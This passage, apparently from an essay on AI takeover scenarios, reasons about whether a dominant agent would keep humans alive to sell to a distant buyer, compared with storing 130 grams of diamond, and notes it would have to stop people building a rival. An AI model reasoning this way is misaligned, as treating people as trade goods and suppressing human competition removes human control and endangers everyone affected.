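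A buyer might give more for living people, or for proof that the seller had treated them well. But if the nearest such buyer was a billion light-years away, the agent would have to wait at least a billion years to learn what it would offer. Until an offer came, if one ever did, the agent would have to keep people alive and stop them from building a rival, which would be much harder than keeping the 130 grams of diamond.
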